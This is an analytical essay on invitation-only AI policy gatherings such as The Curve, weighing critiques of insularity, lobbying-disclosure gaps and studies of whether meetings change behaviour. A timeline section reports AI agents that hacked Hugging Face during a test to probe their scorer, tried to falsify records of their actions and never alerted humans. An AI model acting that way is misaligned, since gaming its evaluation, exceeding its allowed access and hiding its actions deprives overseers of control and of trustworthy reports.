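Mowshowitz enjoyed the 2025 conference and said that every substantive conversation had made him feel smarter. He also quoted a less comfortable account by the pseudonymous guest Deepfates, who tried claiming to work for a rogue AI and to be building technology to spread autonomous agents. People responded with "polite confusion". Deepfates found it a bit unreal that people discussed the end of the world while behaving as they would at any other conference.

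Mowshowitz thought anyone who said that could hope for little better than polite confusion. One of his readers disagreed and said that someone should have asked Deepfates why they were doing it, questioned the reasons, and perhaps offered them something in return for doing less of it. Mowshowitz thought Deepfates would be fine with AI systems ending up in charge, an outcome many other guests had come to the conference to prevent. He conceded that some strong disagreements "were present, but didn't get discussed". As far as he knew, he and Deepfates never spoke.

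He avoided some arguments himself. When someone in a group of four suggested debating how soon advanced AI would arrive, he said no. The others overruled him, and after a while he walked away.

Guests can also avoid each other by choosing different sessions. Lambert spent the three-day event debating when AGI (AI with human-level general ability) would arrive, and concluded that everyone there was "totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". Mowshowitz, at the same event, mostly stayed away from those debates and got the opposite impression, that many people were quietly assuming AI would stop improving not far from where it was. A convenor can invite people from every camp and still find that the camps don't mix.

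Supporters also worry about what happens after the gatherings end. Leicht wrote that it was easy to come away from The Curve optimistic, and much of his essay is about how to keep that "spark" while politics outside the conference is getting worse. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, wrote that the distance between the conference and the rest of the world "remains vast".

### What has to be true

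This case holds only if the meetings create ties that would not otherwise exist. Some guests, such as Toner and Khan, also attend FAR.AI's conference in Washington, so a weekend in Berkeley may do little more than maintain their existing acquaintance. A union leader who has never met an alignment researcher has more to gain from attending.

Ideas raised at the meetings also have to influence decisions. Mowshowitz's warning about weak penalties in Europe makes no difference unless someone who heard it changes the code or how officials enforce it.

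Finally, the case for these gatherings depends on contact improving people's judgement, and Lambert gave a reason to doubt that it always does. He noticed that many guests took for granted that AI would automate research engineers, then researchers, and then perhaps improve without limit, and argued only about the dates. Washington staff who adopt this view will be better prepared if it is right, but will take the mistake back to Washington if it is wrong.

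## The case against them

Critics of private AI gatherings want different and sometimes opposite things. Trade unions and rights groups think the organisers overlook the people AI harms. Others worry that lab employees can influence legislators over dinner without leaving a record. Open-source developers and investors complain that they hear about new rules only after safety advocates have helped to write them. Inviting more venture capitalists to satisfy the investors would probably make the unions angrier, so the complaints need separate answers.

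### Guests who already expect AI to be transformative

The Curve's preference for guests who expect AI to transform society keeps some positions out of the discussion. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society would like AI to have a humbler role. In Hendrix's podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), she suggested applying it to specific problems such as diagnosing disease, because a tool that does one job is easier to understand and control. She declined to offer a grand vision to compete with superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, calls superintelligence hypothetical in a position paper and objects to treating it as inevitable.

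Someone could agree with AlgorithmWatch and still get into The Curve, since AI might transform society without becoming superintelligent. But few guests there will tell a legislator to spend the year on a more mundane problem, such as errors in automated welfare decisions. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hendrix in 2024 that legislators have limited time, and that spending it on speculative risks delays work on problems with solutions they could test now. Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, fewer people would call the loss of control over AI purely speculative, but her point about limited time still holds.

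In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the best-known academic study of the people who work on these risks, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. The researchers analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

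In "AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed", an episode of the podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said that she and her colleagues started their research with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had set up before his exchange went bankrupt. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They could find work through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose job board lists posts at AI companies and in government. Most of those she interviewed struck her as very earnest. Not all identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some people she met wore its merchandise and said they just liked the community.

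Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose social life and research support each other. A student might join a campus group, find a forum through it, read papers there and later take a job at a lab. Because members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, they steadily influence how everyone else discusses AI.

None of the four activities is a conference or a dinner, so the study is only indirect evidence about gatherings. The researchers also chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it with others, so they cannot show that it is more inward-looking. Researchers in AI ethics also publish mostly with each other. Still, the study suggests that counting guests by employer can overstate how varied they are. A lab researcher, a think-tank analyst, a forecaster and a foundation officer may have read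 the same books, used the same forum and relied on the same funder.

The funding is concentrated. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for transformative AI. Transformer, which published this criticism, is itself part of the network. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and Transformer's editor and Coefficient Giving's chief executive were both on the speaker list for The Curve in 2026.

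Invitation-only gatherings can favor insiders without anyone intending it. Alex Altair, an independent alignment researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to check a stranger first. An organizer with a few months to fill 300 places has the same reason to choose people she can vouch for. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

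That habit also reduces outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie judged the papers alone, but his statistical upper limit for how common such checks are was still only 28%. Legislators who hear alignment results at a gathering may overestimate how many people have checked them.

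### The Bletchley letter

The British government faced the same complaint in 2023, when it held an AI Safety Summit with a closed guest list at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, which represents 5.5 million British workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists other signatories, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

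The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They also objected to the programme, which in their view concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to discuss people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, lenders who profile applicants by postcode, police forces that rely on discredited predictions, and the artists and small businesses that large technology companies squeeze out. They asked for an equal say at the summit and in the work that followed.

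The letter is good evidence of who felt excluded, but it cannot show what the guests neglected, because the signatories wrote it before anyone had spoken at the summit. The exclusion was also incomplete, as ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* acknowledges that "a very few selected representatives from civil society" took part. The signatories also had their own public forum in London the day before the summit, though they could not question ministers and lab executives there.

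Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, had announced that only 100 people could attend the summit because the venue was small. The venue's size explains the number of guests but not who they were, since ten of the 100 places could have gone to unions.

### Does inviting more critics help?

Some of the excluded groups now get invitations, so the criticism that The Curve admits only technologists and their friends is out of date. The AFL-CIO signed the Bletchley letter, and in 2026 the head of its technology institute, Lauren McFerran, was on The Curve's list of speakers. The list also included April Verrett, president of the Service Employees International Union, and two populist critics of AI, Joe Allen and Amy Kremer, who chairs a group called Humans First.

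But the Golden Gate Institute for AI still decides which critics come. Allen fits its description of a suitable guest because he thinks AI will transform society and dreads the result. A nurse who simply thinks her hospital's new software is bad would be harder to fit into that description. Attending can also put critics at odds with the people they represent. Pariser reported in 2025 that union members were pushing back against their leaders for dealing with AI or the labs at all. A union president at The Curve may therefore be speaking for members who did not want her to attend.

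Another reply is that the safety community was never as narrow as its critics think. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) cites Ahmed's study but points to members from many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI heavily. Frazier thinks this variety makes them hard to dismiss as insular. However, he counts people who have raised similar doubts without calling themselves part of the community, and a definition that loose is bound to make the community look varied. Ahmed and colleagues were also describing people who share values and methods, and such people can live in many countries.

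Defenders can also point out that every consultation is selective, since even an open call for written comments favours organisations with staff to write them. But when an American federal agency proposes a regulation, it generally has to publish the text, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones, while a convenor can turn down an applicant without giving a reason. This difference hardly matters for a weekend of conversation, but it matters more if a legislator treats the weekend as her only consultation.

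The new invitations address the complaint that particular groups were shut out, but not the complaint about the shared starting assumption. An organizer could address the second by dropping the requirement, or by giving a few prominent sessions to people who think the whole subject gets too much attention.

### Lab staff and legislators

Company influence would be a problem even with a balanced guest list. Lab employees at these gatherings spend hours with people who write the laws that govern their employers. Pariser counted lobbyists and political advisers among the guests at the 2025 Curve, and some sessions were off the record. Ahmed told Hendrix that technology companies exploit Americans' fear of falling behind China, which makes officials more willing to accept the companies' own ideas for regulating them. In 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear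 to get rules that suited it.

After his closing speech at The Curve that year, Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested a liability shield for companies that report on the dangers of their own models. This might be good policy, since a company that fears being sued has a reason to keep quiet, but it would also benefit Anthropic. The public knows about the suggestion because Clark made it in front of a large audience and Pariser wrote it down. If a lab employee suggested the same thing to a congressman over dinner, the public would probably never know.

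American lobbying law would rarely help. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid communication with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials about legislation, regulations or policy. It exempts committee testimony and publicly available speeches, among other things, but has no exception for dinners or conferences, so a conversation about a bill can count as a "lobbying contact" wherever it takes place.

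The lobbying registration rules leave a gap. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her working time for that employer on lobbying, including preparation, over three months. A full-time researcher works about 520 hours in that period, so if she spent 15 hours of a weekend at The Curve talking to members of Congress about AI bills, that would be about 3% of her time.

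The large labs also employ registered lobbyists, who report every quarter which bills and issues they worked on, which chambers or agencies they contacted, and roughly how much they spent. They do not have to name the officials or say when and where they met. If an OpenAI lobbyist discussed a bill with Representative Sara Jacobs in Berkeley, the report would list the bill and the House of Representatives, just as it would if they had met in her office.

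The federal act does not apply to state legislators. For a dinner with a California state senator, the relevant law is the state's Political Reform Act of 1974, which also covers direct conversation with officials to influence legislation, with no exemption for social occasions. An outside consultant becomes a lobbyist by earning $2,000 in a month for such contact. A company's own employee generally becomes one by spending a third of her paid time on it in a month, or about 57 hours in a full-time job. Four three-hour dinners would take 12 hours, and they might not count at all if she went on her own time.

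Public records cover gifts to officials better than conversations with them. California officials must generally disclose gifts worth $50 or more in a year from one source, and companies that employ lobbyists must itemise what they spend on meals for officials. Members of the House of Representatives need approval before a private sponsor pays for a trip and must disclose the trip afterwards. A sponsored flight to The Curve would therefore appear in public records, but a guest who paid his own way might not, and the filings would not show what anyone discussed.

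Rules that apply to meetings instead of lobbyists would cover more contacts. European commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. But the rule as first written excluded private, social and spontaneous encounters, which make up much of a weekend conference.

The usual reply is that bills go through public hearings, where opponents can testify. Legislators can amend the text, and anyone can read it before the vote. This limits what a lab can gain from a friendly dinner, because it has to defend a self-serving clause in public. But a hearing does not show where a clause came from. A legislator who knew that Clark's company wanted a liability shield might have questioned the clause more closely than one who thought it was a neutral idea from a conference.

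The complaint about company influence is much weaker for The Curve than for small dinners. A lab that wants to talk privately with a congressman can ask for a meeting in his office, and federal lobbying reports would describe that meeting no more fully than a conversation at The Curve. At the Berkeley gathering he would also meet the lab's rivals and critics, as well as journalists wearing press badges, so it would be a poor place to seek secrecy. A dinner with a dozen guests has few of these safeguards, especially if the host invites only one side.

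Private conversation can also weaken a company's control over what its staff say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research for unflattering implications before publication. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Over dinner, an employee can tell a legislator what those reviewers would have cut. The legislator then has to judge whether she is hearing a worried individual or the company's position, which she could not learn from a disclosure form.

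### Rules that arrive already written

Open-source developers have a practical reason to want to be consulted early. A draft bill might require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model. A lab that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but a developer who has published a model for download could not, because the copies are on other people's machines. An open-source engineer would notice this quickly. If nobody invites one, the requirement may reach the published bill, which is harder to change because its author has already announced it, gathered supporters and perhaps promised them not to weaken it.

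Many of these developers are volunteers or work for small companies without policy staff. Investors have policy staff, but they may own shares in dozens of start-ups that a rule would affect. Both groups object to being told about a framework they could have helped choose. In the fight over SB 1047, some opponents charged that its supporters had drafted the bill in secret. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* alleges that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, wrote it "in all but name". The same essay reports that nearly everyone relevant outside effective altruism had opposed the bill for months, so they knew about it well before the fight ended. An advocacy group can also help write a bill without a private gathering, and California legislators often introduce bills that outside groups have proposed.

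Both groups now have people at The Curve. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were on the 2026 speaker list. Their presence helps if a legislator tries out an idea there before drafting a bill, but not if the bill took shape at a smaller meeting they never heard about. One employee of a well-known company also cannot know the problems of every volunteer project.

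The legislative process answers this complaint better than the one about company influence, because developers mainly need to see the text in time to change it. In California, a committee normally cannot act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction, and the final version must be online for 72 hours before the last vote. Legislators can get around the longer wait by replacing the contents of an older bill, but an engineer who spots the shutdown problem can still raise it. Legislators may not listen, since removing a clause usually takes more effort than keeping it out of the first draft.

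Investors have less to complain about. Pariser reported in 2025 that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Perault's firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were helping to launch a $100 million political fund to oppose AI regulation. Wealthy donors worried about AI were spending large sums on the other side. People with that much money can get a legislator's attention whether or not they are invited. A volunteer who maintains an open model usually cannot, and would gain more from seeing the draft early than from being invited to a gathering in Berkeley.

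## The view that they change little

Sceptics doubt that private gatherings change anything, though supporters and critics both assume they do. In the sceptics' view, a convenor invites people who already have influence, and when those people later write a law or start a research programme, the convenor deserves credit only for choosing them well.

### Guests who would have acted anyway

The Curve looks for accomplished guests, who will go on to do notable things whether or not they learn anything in Berkeley. Comparing them with people who did not attend produces selection bias, because the accomplishments that got them invited also make later success more likely.

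Suppose 1,000 people work on AI policy and 100 of them are well connected. In any year, a well-connected person has a 30% chance of doing something notable, such as getting a bill introduced, and everyone else has a 2% chance. A convenor invites 100 of the 1,000, including 80 who are well connected, and the gathering has no effect. Over the next year, about 24 of the 100 guests do something notable, as do about 24 of the 900 people who weren't invited. The guests' rate is about nine times as high, and the convenor could truthfully say so in a pitch to sponsors. Comparing the 80 well-connected guests with the 20 well-connected people who weren't invited removes the gap, since both groups have a 30% chance.

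Selection bias is a good reason to doubt large claims about these events, but the same arithmetic doesn't rule out small effects. If the weekend raised the well-connected guests' chances from 30% to 33%, it would add two or three achievements a year, which might make the conference worthwhile. But luck alone typically moves the total by about four in either direction, so nobody could detect the effect by counting. Some researchers have avoided selection bias by studying cases in which chance decided who met whom.

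People also tend to credit a change to whatever came just before it. A policy adviser who attends a gathering every month will always have been to one shortly before she changes her mind, so she may credit it even if it had no influence. This mistake is especially easy to make when an outside event affects both the meeting and what follows it. After a frightening accident, conference guests talk about accidents and legislators write bills about them. Because the bills take longer to write, they come after the conference and can seem to result from it.

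### July to December 2026

A good test of this view is the idea, raised by several speakers at The Curve in October 2026, that AI capability might need an upper limit. Newton called it the most striking idea he heard there and thought it might be a preview of a more public discussion. He wrote that such limits could amount to a ban on superhuman AI in practice, depending on how far the labs took them. Within two months, Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and two members of Congress on the speaker list had helped draft a bill that would let the government restrict how fast AI improves.

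Told like that, the conference seems to have started something. A fuller timeline of 2026 makes this less likely:

- 9 July: Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) covered a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade.
- 28 July: The lab employees' letter on slowing AI, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.
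- By the end of July: OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test, and outside researchers had begun to investigate.
- 5 August: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four ways for the government to slow development, starting with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
- 9 September: Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".
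- 10 September: Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.
- 12 September: CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) covered an essay in which Dario Amodei called for slower progress.
- 2 to 4 October: The Curve took place.
- 19 November: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
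- 30 November: Amodei announced the training delay in a second essay, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
- 4 December: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reviewed a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

### What was already public

The hack is the most obvious rival explanation for the mood in Berkeley. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the hack in late August. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, explained what had alarmed people. The agents had already worked out how to get the answer to any question on their test. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found the answers. They also tried to falsify records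 of their actions. The investigators found only three to six cases of an agent briefly considering alerting a human, and no agent did so. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Newton was therefore writing about calls for a slowdown a month before the conference. In October he wrote that the questions there felt more urgent than in earlier years because of the hack and a set of blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about their progress towards AI systems that can build their successors. He did not give the conference itself as a reason. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a report on a picnic about AI risk later that month, traced the wider public concern to the hack, an Anthropic researcher's resignation and alarming risk estimates from other insiders.

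Amodei had also changed his position by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that it was now necessary, and he gave much the same two reasons as Newton: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the hack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. We have only his own account of the change, but he gave it three weeks before the conference, so the conference cannot have caused it.

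The speakers' idea of an upper limit was narrower than slowing down, since a company under a speed limit can still build superintelligence eventually. But proposals for upper limits were public too. A statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had circulated the previous autumn. Lifland and colleagues defined pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed, which amounts to an upper limit that rises over time. One of their four options was a cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess was a rule allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

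Campaigners and forecasters had argued for upper limits before October, but the people making the argument then may have been new. It would be news if lab executives had started to agree.

Neither of the later developments was an upper limit. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), presents five principles, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", as the next steps after his September plan. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a permanent upper limit would eventually amount to stopping. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said he had delayed training from November to January mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting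 to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the essay did not go far enough and wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, also shows no sign of a tougher line after the conference. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. But Anthropic may have written the draft before October, so it is weak evidence either way.

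### What would show that the weekend mattered

The best lead is the speaker list, which included Beyer and Jacobs. Hashim and colleagues call Beyer and Jacobs's bill the first to deal directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, a federal body that evaluates AI models, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors of the two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Lori Trahan, were not on the list.

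That fits the idea that The Curve influenced the bill, but three bills are a very small sample. If exactly one of them was going to deal with pacing, there was a one in three chance that it would be Beyer and Jacobs's bill by luck alone. Selection weakens the evidence further, because Beyer was already the kind of legislator who gets invited. He introduced a bill on AI transparency in December 2023, eleven months before the first Curve, and might well have written a strong bill anyway. Maloy, the third sponsor, was not on the list.

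In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Beyer attributed the bill's urgency to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". He may have heard some of those warnings in Berkeley, but experts had been giving them in public since July.

Earlier drafts of the bill would help settle the matter. If a September draft had no limit on the growth of capabilities and a mid-October draft had one, the weekend would be a plausible source. An email from an aide passing on the idea from a session would make the case strong. If the limit was already in the September draft, the weekend could at most have encouraged the sponsors to keep it.

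For the labs, the equivalent evidence would be each speaker's view of an upper limit before and after the conference, which outsiders cannot check while the speakers are anonymous. They would also need to compare the speakers with similar executives who did not attend. If those executives' views changed just as much that autumn, the hack would be a more likely cause than the conversations.

### Learning that others agree

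A meeting can also change what people are willing to say in public without changing their opinions, and sceptics who look only for changed opinions would miss this effect.

Suppose five lab executives each privately favour an upper limit on AI capability. Saying so alone would annoy investors, so each will speak out only if she expects at least two of the others to do the same. Each wrongly assumes the others disagree, so all five stay silent, and everyone takes the silence as a sign that nobody wants a limit.

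Now suppose a pollster privately tells each executive that all five agree. This may not be enough, because the first executive knows what the others think but not whether they have heard the result too. If they haven't, they still expect to be alone and will say nothing, so she would be speaking alone. Even if all five have heard the result, each can wonder whether the others know that everyone has.

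The doubt disappears if three of them say it aloud in a room with all five present. Each executive hears the statement, sees the others hear it and knows that they saw her hear it. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each of the five can now expect others to join her if she speaks publicly, and all of them might do so the following week, even though a survey would show no change in their private opinions.

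The July letter had already done this for slowing AI in general. The names were public, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that they included Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, valued the letter partly as evidence that such a letter could get so much support. When he wrote, the day after it came out, the number of signatures had risen from 1,134 to 1,224. Some of the 90 new signatories may have been waiting for other people to sign first, though some probably just hadn't heard about the letter.

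An upper limit on capability fits the idea better. The signatories had asked only for the means to slow down, in wording that Fortune (2026) found careful and slightly vague. Someone could therefore sign and still want superintelligence eventually. A lab employee at The Curve might not have known how many colleagues favoured a limit until several speakers told the audience that they did. Newton treated their agreement as news, which suggests it was not yet widely known.

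But The Curve's guests are hardly typical, and hearing several speakers agree there could lead them to overestimate support for a limit elsewhere. The explanation also requires some of those people to later support a limit under their own names, and Amodei's second essay is not an example of this.

Six weeks after the conference, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called even the broader agreement on pacing a "fragile consensus" and complained that no one knew what pacing meant in practice. People may all know that pacing is popular without knowing which version others would support.

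Common knowledge is also more likely to change what people say than what companies do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs to players in a game where each does better by racing ahead, whatever the others do. If that is right, a lab still has a reason to keep going even after it learns that its rivals would also like to slow down. Newton pointed out that limits on AI capability would need enforcement methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic slowed down on its own in November, but only for about six weeks. Amodei called even that slowdown very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

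## Does meeting in person change what people do?

Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether meeting in person leads people to do things they would not otherwise have done. No organiser of an AI gathering is known to have assigned places at random to test this, but researchers who study science have come much closer to such a test. Their subjects are mostly academics, whose papers and grant applications record whom they work with.

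### Strangers in the same room

The cleanest test took place at Harvard over three evenings in early 2012. The university was offering $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as PET scans, and every application had to include someone who had attended one of the evenings. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, participants took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and looking at the other posters in the room. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with every participant's poster and contact details, so the only advantage of having shared a room was the chance to talk.

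Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together about a month later than pairs who had been in different rooms (0.28% compared with 0.16%). Rooms were assigned at random, so ambitious people seeking each other out cannot explain the gap.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so twelve rooms produced roughly eight extra pairs. The result is barely statistically significant. In two-thirds of the applications, a single attendee had teamed up with people who had not attended.

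In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked 306 of the participants over the next six years. Electronic badges had recorded who stood face to face with whom. On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together than other pairs. The exception was pairs whose medical fields partly overlapped, such as a neurologist and someone working on both neurology and hormones. Those who had talked wrote about 1.2 more papers together, although the margin of error extends slightly below zero. Pairs from the same field who had talked wrote about one paper fewer together and cited each other less, perhaps because they realised they were competitors. Only 1.9% of the pairs had partly overlapping fields, so the positive result should be replicated before convenors rely on it.

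The effects were much larger at Scialog, a series of three-day meetings where about 50 early-career scientists discuss a shared topic and then form teams to apply for funding. The organiser uses an algorithm to assign them to groups, some with only three or four people. *Dynamics of social interaction* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) found that for pairs who did not know each other beforehand, sharing one of these small groups multiplied their chance of forming a team by 8.7.

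The algorithm took account of people's interests and of who already knew whom, so the assignment was not purely random. Zajdela and colleagues therefore calculated how much time the eventual teammates would have spent together under each of 2,500 other timetables that one of the conferences could have used. The real timetable gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives did, which would be unlikely if they had been bound to find each other anyway.

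Scialog was a favourable setting because the groups were tiny, funding was available at the end, and people had to pick their teammates before going home, while their conversations were still fresh. The researchers warn that a chance meeting at a coffee machine may work differently.

Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, studied teams of three at the same meetings. Half an hour together in a group of three multiplied the odds that those three would form a team by 22. When only two of the three had met, the same amount of contact multiplied the odds by 2.4. The analysis rests on 52 teams out of about 114,000 possible, and Zajdela and Landry say it is not causal evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier results. If small groups matter this much, a dinner for a dozen people could have more effect per guest than a conference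 for 350.

### The meeting a hurricane stopped

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours to go because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Several thousand political scientists were about to travel there. The programme was already public, so researchers know who would have attended.

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin treated the cancellation as a natural experiment. The people on the 2012 programme had won their places in the same way as those in earlier years, but the weather kept them from meeting. To allow for other changes in the profession, the researchers used a similar meeting in the Midwest, which had gone ahead that April, as a comparison. They measured how collaboration changed among participants in each series between 2009 and 2012, using data on 17,467 academics.

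About 16% of the people on a programme later wrote a new paper with someone else on the same programme. The cancellation lowered that figure by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. Among the 4,203 people on the 2012 programme, that is about 100 academics who would otherwise have found a co-author there.

Collaboration fell between people from different institutions, while colleagues from the same university, who could meet at work, collaborated about as much as before. The lost collaborations also tended to be between people working on closely related subjects, although this pattern is less clear among the participants who were certain to have attended.

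Campos and colleagues found no clear change in how many papers people published overall after missing the conference, but there were hints that they wrote with different people. Partnerships formed at a conference may still have been better, since papers by people who had met at one that went ahead appeared in journals ranked about five places higher on average.

In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used the same storm cancellation to study 29,142 papers. They found that being on the programme of a meeting that took place raised a paper's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Citing a paper takes much less commitment than co-writing one, but it is the closest of the outcomes in these studies to agenda-setting, because it means another researcher noticed the idea and thought it worth mentioning.

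### A week away and a seat on a panel

Gordon Research Conferences resemble The Curve more than the Harvard evenings do. A committee usually chooses 80 to 150 scientists from the applicants. They spend a week at a remote site, where they eat together and have informal activities in the afternoons.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, collected attendance lists with 1,254 names from 15 biology conferences held between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two scientists who had not gone but worked on the same topics and had similar experience, publications, collaborations and citations. Before the conferences, the two groups' careers had followed much the same path. Afterwards, attendees who had never worked with anyone else there collaborated with other attendees 9.4% more. Among those who already had a collaborator there, the increase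 was 19.5%.

Matching solves only part of the selection problem. If two scientists have identical records but only one is looking for new collaborators, that one is more likely to apply. Chai and Freeman tried to address this partly by using how far people lived from the venue, which affects attendance for reasons that may have little to do with ambition. They had also wanted to compare accepted applicants who attended with those who stayed at home, but the organiser's privacy concerns prevented it. The Curve's organisers could make that comparison, since they presumably know which accepted applicants never bought a ticket.

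People with existing collaborators gained more, which gives some support to sceptics, who suspect that a weekend in Berkeley mostly helps people keep up with those they already know. But strangers also gained, and junior scientists gained more than senior ones.

Some private meetings also require their members to reach decisions, such as the US National Institutes of Health panels where scientists judge grant applications. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* uses differences in when people served to estimate how sitting on a panel together affects later citations. Pairs who had served together cited each other more, for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. If meeting only made people aware of each other's work, one meeting should have produced nearly the full effect. The increase suggests that familiarity also matters, which would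 favour monthly dinners over an annual conference.

### Companies learn most if they are already well known

Only one of these studies is about companies, and it covers computer science. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) examined 6,846 conferences held between 1996 and 2010, in which 4,800 firms took part. It tested whether firms were more likely to use research if it was presented at a conference they attended, measuring use by the references in their patents.

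Firms go to conferences on subjects they already care about, so a simple comparison would exaggerate how much attending influences them. Baruffaldi and Poege used direct flights to address this problem. Suppose a firm attends a conference in Vancouver, where two equally relevant papers could be presented. One paper's author has a direct flight to Vancouver and goes, while the other's would have to change planes twice and presents elsewhere. Flight routes don't affect how useful a paper is to the firm, so if firms cite papers more when their authors had direct flights, the conference is probably the reason.

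Firms cited those papers more, but only if they had contributed several papers or had both presented research and sponsored the conference. Firms that sponsored a conference without presenting research, or that made only a minimal scientific contribution, learned nothing measurable. The gains went mainly to already prominent firms and scientists, and were larger when the scientist was a man. Roughly 10% of the firms accounted for 90% of corporate papers and sponsorships.

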